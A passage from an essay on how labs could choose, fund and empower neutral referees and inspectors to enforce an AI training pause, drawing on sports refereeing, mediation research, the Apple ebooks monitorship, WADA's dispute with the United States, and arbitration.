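Biased referees can improve, however. In 2007, newspapers and television widely reported a study by Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers, which found that American professional basketball players were more likely to be called for fouls when the officials were of a different race. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, compared the seasons before and after the publicity. They found that the bias continued from 2003 to 2006 but found none from 2007 to 2010. The league said it had never discussed the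 study with the referees or changed their training or incentives, according to Brookings' *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*. The researchers first thought the referees had probably corrected themselves, but their published paper doesn't rule out other explanations, including changes in how the players behaved.

Price and Wolfers could detect the bias because basketball officials make thousands of recorded calls. An AI referee might make only a handful of important rulings a year. If it ruled against lab A in 60% of disputes and against lab B in 40%, a statistician would need more than 90 disputes from each lab for a good chance of showing this wasn't luck. A referee who knew the labs were counting might also rule against B merely because it had last ruled against A. Outsiders would therefore have to judge an AI referee mainly by the reasons for each ruling.

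### When a biased go-between is easier to believe

The political scientist Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that bias can sometimes make a mediator more credible. Suppose two countries are arguing over territory, and a mediator warns the first that the second will fight unless it gets some of the land. If the first country believes the warning, it gives way and there is no war. A neutral mediator who only wants peace would therefore give this warning whether or not it was true, so the first country has good reason to ignore it. A mediator who wants the first country to keep its land would ask it to give some up only if the danger were real, so the first country has good reason to believe that mediator.

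Kydd's examples are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the islands. Haig sympathised with Britain, and Galtieri didn't believe the warning, although it was true. In 1999 Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, told the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges that others doubt the threat of invasion persuaded Milosevic.

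A similar problem could arise in a pause, because many of the people qualified to inspect a lab want AI to slow down. An inspector who badly wants the pause to last may overlook a small breach, since reporting it could end the agreement. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic has stopped training. If the inspector would always confirm a real stop, but would also confirm a false one 60% of the time, a favourable report raises OpenAI's estimate only to 62.5%. An inspector who worked for OpenAI might confirm a real stop 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, in which case the same report would raise the estimate to 90%.

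That doesn't make OpenAI's inspector a good judge, because Anthropic would expect the inspector to see breaches that weren't there, which raises Anthropic's risk of a false finding, q. Kydd's argument doesn't apply to judges, since the model covers only a mediator who passes on information and can't judge or punish anyone. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd (2006) finds that a mediator trying to get two sides to trust each other is ineffective if they favour one side. So is a mediator who cares only about cooperation, though wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias.

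Governments seem to make the same distinction. Gent and Shannon (2011), in *Bias and the Effectiveness of Third-Party Conflict Management Mechanisms*, studied disputes over rivers, seas and land, and found that biased outsiders were less likely to act as arbitrators, who decide a case. For an AI pause, this suggests letting each lab choose some of the inspectors who visit its rivals, much as ABACC does with Argentina and Brazil, and leaving the verdict to people no lab controls. The inspectors would need to be outside experts, because a lab's own employees would learn its rivals' trade secrets.

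### Apple and the monitor its opponents chose

For two years, Apple had to live with a referee it distrusted. In 2013 a federal judge, Denise Cote, found that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, and ordered an outside monitor to review its antitrust policies and staff training. *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), a Second Circuit appeals court opinion, recounts that the Justice Department and the states that had sued Apple nominated the monitor. Apple could object to their choice but couldn't propose anyone without their agreement. In October 2013 Cote appointed their candidate, the lawyer Michael Bromwich, and Apple was soon in dispute with him.

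| What Apple alleged | How Bromwich or the judge answered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| He asked to interview directors within six days, although he was to assess the policies as they stood after 90 days | Cote had told him to start fast | An appeals panel confined him to checking policies and training, not whether staff obeyed the law |
| He wrote directly to Apple's chief executive and board | Apple was using its lawyers "as a shield" | Cote noted that staff could have a lawyer present at interviews |
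| He charged $1,265 an hour, and billed $138,432 in two weeks | Apple had no say in fees, which needed only the plaintiffs' approval | Cote said that the fees had to be reasonable and customary |
| He filed a sworn statement alongside the plaintiffs' arguments against Apple | He was replying to criticism of his work | The appeals court disapproved but didn't remove him |

In January 2014 Cote refused to disqualify Bromwich. The appeals court upheld that decision in May 2015 but called the way Bromwich had filed his statement "the opposite of best practice". Reuters' *Apple Fails to Disqualify Antitrust Monitor in Ebooks Case* (2015) reported that a concurring judge also blamed Apple, which "largely sat on its hands" instead of objecting promptly. That October the Justice Department complained about Apple's lack of cooperation but told Cote that the company had put a satisfactory programme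 in place, and she ended the monitorship.

Apple had reason to suspect the monitor, Bromwich. Its opponents had nominated him and approved his fees, and he had helped them in court. Bromwich had also misjudged the job. All his earlier monitorships had come from settlements, and he seems to have expected the same welcome from a company that was still appealing. Apple complied anyway because a court order backed him. Its objections led to a much clearer definition of what he could ask for.

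### The United States against the World Anti-Doping Agency

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) oversees drug testing in international sport. Governments and the Olympic movement share its funding and board. In early 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. China's authorities concluded that spice containers in a hotel kitchen had contaminated their food, and punished nobody. Grohmann (2026) of Reuters recounts that WADA accepted this explanation. Several swimmers from the group then won medals at the Tokyo Olympics. The public learned of the case only in April 2024, when journalists uncovered it.

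American critics accused WADA of a cover-up. One statement to the Senate Commerce Committee said it had let China "sweep 23 TMZ positive cases under the rug". WADA replied that it had no evidence to disprove contamination and would have lost an appeal. It then hired Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, to review its conduct. Cottier found no favouritism towards China and thought the decision not to appeal was reasonable, but his review didn't settle the matter because WADA had picked him.

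The United States then stopped paying. It missed the deadline for its 2024 dues of $3.6 million, so American representatives lost their right to sit on WADA's board and executive committee (AFP, *US withholds $3.6m payment to WADA*, 2025). It withheld the next year's dues too, and in February 2026 Trump signed a law demanding an independent audit. WADA answered that its accounts were already independently audited every year (eNCA, *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*). Its president, Witold Banka, called the agency "financially very stable" that month (AP, *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*, 2026). By late November the unpaid American dues had reached $11.4 million, and WADA's risk committee ranked its finances as its biggest risk (Carveth, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*, 2026).

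WADA has acted on its own doubts about national agencies. From January 2027, the host country's agency won't choose which athletes to test at the Olympics, including the American agency at the 2028 Los Angeles Games. WADA's executive committee approved the change unanimously despite American opposition (Xinhua, *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition*, 2026). Banka had said the aim was to protect the Games from allegations of bias by the host, "whether justified or not" (Xinhua, *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events*, 2026). The principle is sensible, and WADA would have been more convincing if it had applied it when choosing its own investigator.

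The United States is withholding its payment to WADA but still follows its rules, probably because American athletes want to go to the Olympics. Travis Tygart, who runs the American anti-doping agency and supports withholding the money, said in his *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart* that the agency would keep applying WADA's code and that American athletes could still compete. When the International Olympic Committee awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City, it reserved the right to withdraw them if the United States undermined WADA's authority.

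### Judges who couldn't compel anyone

Apple had to answer to a court, and the United States stood to lose the Olympics. A private AI referee would need to give labs something similar to lose, and medieval trade fairs offer a precedent. In 1990 Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast published a model of the fairs in Champagne, where merchants from distant cities often traded with people they would never meet again. Private judges settled their disputes but could not seize a loser's goods.

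In the model, a merchant pays the judge a small fee before each deal to find out whether the other merchant has ignored an earlier ruling. Only merchants who have made this check can later bring a complaint about the deal. If the judge awards damages against a merchant who cheated and that merchant refuses to pay, the refusal goes on record and other merchants stop trading honestly with the cheat. A merchant who expects to do enough business will therefore pay. The judge could demand bribes, but stays honest if future fees are worth more than the bribes.

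AI labs deal repeatedly with some of the same cloud companies, chip suppliers and large customers. Suppose these partners agreed to check a public register and refuse business to any lab that ignored a ruling. In the earlier example, a cheating lab had to lose at least 20 points for a penalty to deter it. If the lab lost two points for each month without its partners, they would have to refuse its business for at least ten months.

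Suppliers may not be able to hold a lab to a pause by refusing to deal with it. A lab that owned enough chips could finish its training run without them, and a single supplier could make a lot of money by continuing to sell to it. Companies that jointly refuse to deal with a lab might also face an antitrust case of their own. Modern arbitrators have stronger support than the judges in Champagne, because courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce their awards. But a court wouldn't enforce an award under an unlawful agreement to pause, so the labs would still need the exemption or the law that Felstead discusses.

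### Choosing the judges

Companies in arbitration often distrust their rivals, but the two sides usually share control over who decides the case. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third to chair the panel. Either side can also challenge an arbitrator who has a conflict of interest.

Party-appointed arbitrators may not be neutral. Puig and Strezhnev, in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, gave arbitration experts invented cases and varied which side had appointed them. The experts tended to favour the side that had appointed them. *Reconceptualizing the party-appointed arbitrator and the meaning of impartiality* (2023) dismisses most of the empirical claims against such arbitrators as "deeply flawed", but the experiment avoids one problem with evidence from real disputes, where parties pick people who already agree with them. Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and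 International Arbitrators* explains one remedy, which is not to tell arbitrators who appointed them. That would be hard to keep secret among the few people who know frontier AI well. If both appointees back their own side, the chair decides the case alone, so the choice of chair matters most.

Five labs planning a pause could agree on a list of 15 possible judges. Each lab could remove two names before the pause began, leaving at least five, and a random draw could pick three of the remaining judges for each dispute. No lab could choose its judge or block every candidate, which addresses Apple's complaint. The draw also uses the random assignment that helped in Gujarat. A lab could still challenge a judge later over a new conflict of interest, such as a job offer from a competitor.

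### Money, triggers and access

Apple had to pay a monitor whose fees its opponents approved, and AI labs now pay or host evaluators they choose themselves. Both arrangements give someone a reason to be suspicious. A pooled fund would be better, but WADA's experience shows that one unhappy member can strain it. Labs should therefore pay for the whole pause before it starts. At $40 million a year, as in the earlier example, each lab would pay $80 million upfront for a two-year pause and lose its share if it left early.

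The labs also need to settle in advance what triggers a pause and what powers the referee has. Bromwich and Apple spent months arguing over what he could investigate, until the appeals panel adopted a narrow reading. The Stanford students suggest another reason to settle this early, which is that people who have already taken a side apply different standards of fairness to the same evidence. Labs will therefore find it easier to agree on a limit before they know which of them will reach it first. A limit that anyone can count, such as the amount of compute in a training run, also leaves partisans less room to disagree about whether a lab has broken it.

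Each lab will want its rivals inspected as closely as it is, so labs with more compute to check should have more inspectors, and every inspection team should see the same kinds of records. The football evidence also suggests moving inspectors between labs and keeping them off the panel that rules on the labs hosting them. Similarly, under WADA's new Olympic rules, the host country's testers won't collect samples from that country's athletes.

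### Reasons, appeals and leaks

WADA cleared the Chinese swimmers without telling the public, so outsiders couldn't examine its reasons until three years after the swimmers won medals in Tokyo. An AI referee should publish its reasons with each ruling. Publishing them probably won't persuade a lab that has lost, since the best-informed students at Stanford saw the most bias. But it would let people with no stake in the result spot weak arguments, and the basketball study suggests that such attention may improve later decisions.

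A right of appeal can make the agreement much safer for honest labs. Suppose an appeal panel in the running example overturns 60% of the wrongful findings and 10% of the correct ones. The chance of punishing a cheat falls from 0.6 to 0.54, and the chance of punishing an honest lab falls from 0.1 to 0.04. The difference between the two is still 0.5, so cheating is no more attractive than before. But with a penalty of 40 points, the honest lab's expected loss falls from 4 points to 1.6.

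Apple waited 16 months for its appeal, and a closely matched rival could secretly catch up long before that. During the Olympics, by contrast, the Court of Arbitration for Sport keeps arbitrators on site who aim to rule within 24 hours, because a decision after the race is often useless. Disputes about training runs are more complicated, but a panel already familiar with the rules might rule within ten days. The lab should stop the contested work in the meantime and receive compensation from the fund if it wins. A wrongly accused lab would lose ten days, but it should find that bearable if the same rule would stop a cheating rival.

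Leaks need penalties too, and not only for the inspectors. In 2016, while Russia was in a dispute with WADA over doping, hackers stole athletes' medical records from the agency and published some of them. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers, who are unlikely ever to stand trial. With AI labs, the obvious target for a penalty is the competitor that uses a stolen secret. If a secret saves a lab one month and investigators would trace the theft half the time, the penalty would have to hold that lab back at least two months to cancel the expected gain.

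These conditions conflict in places, and a workable agreement would have to compromise.

| Conflict | Possible compromise |
|---|---|
| A fast appeal may miss technical evidence | Rule on whether work must stop within ten days, and settle fines later |
| Published reasons may reveal a lab's methods | Publish the ruling, and show the full evidence only to rivals' outside lawyers and experts, as courts do with trade secrets |
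| Inspectors who know every lab can treat them alike, but carry more secrets | Rotate them slowly, and have one panel compare the teams' reports |
| A fixed trigger becomes outdated as training methods improve | Review it on set dates, and never change it for a case already under way |
| Repeated challenges to judges could stall a case | Limit each lab to one challenge per dispute, decided within two days |

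### Labs are not teams

AI labs would be harder to referee than football teams. A team that loses a match to a wrong decision normally keeps playing, because it needs opponents and a league, and it will have another season. A frontier lab can keep training without its competitors, and it may want to be alone in front. If a bad ruling let one lab gain a large enough lead, its rivals might never catch up.

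A football referee can also see most of the pitch, and millions of viewers can check the replay. An AI referee would see only samples of the work done on thousands of chips, and might not know that another data centre existed. Rivals would distrust it largely because of what it might have missed, and publishing its reasons can't fix that.

In sport, a foul usually hurts the other team, which then complains. Two labs might both prefer a lenient referee, because each could then cut corners on safety, and neither would have any reason to object. Most of the danger would fall on people who had no part in choosing the judges. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* found a similar problem in disputes between American investors and their brokers. The firms knew much more than their customers about the available arbitrators, and competition for appointments made all the arbitrators lean towards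 the industry. If only the labs can remove names from the list of judges, strict ones may disappear first. Some of the people on the list, and some of those who can remove names from it, should therefore neither work for a lab nor own shares in one.
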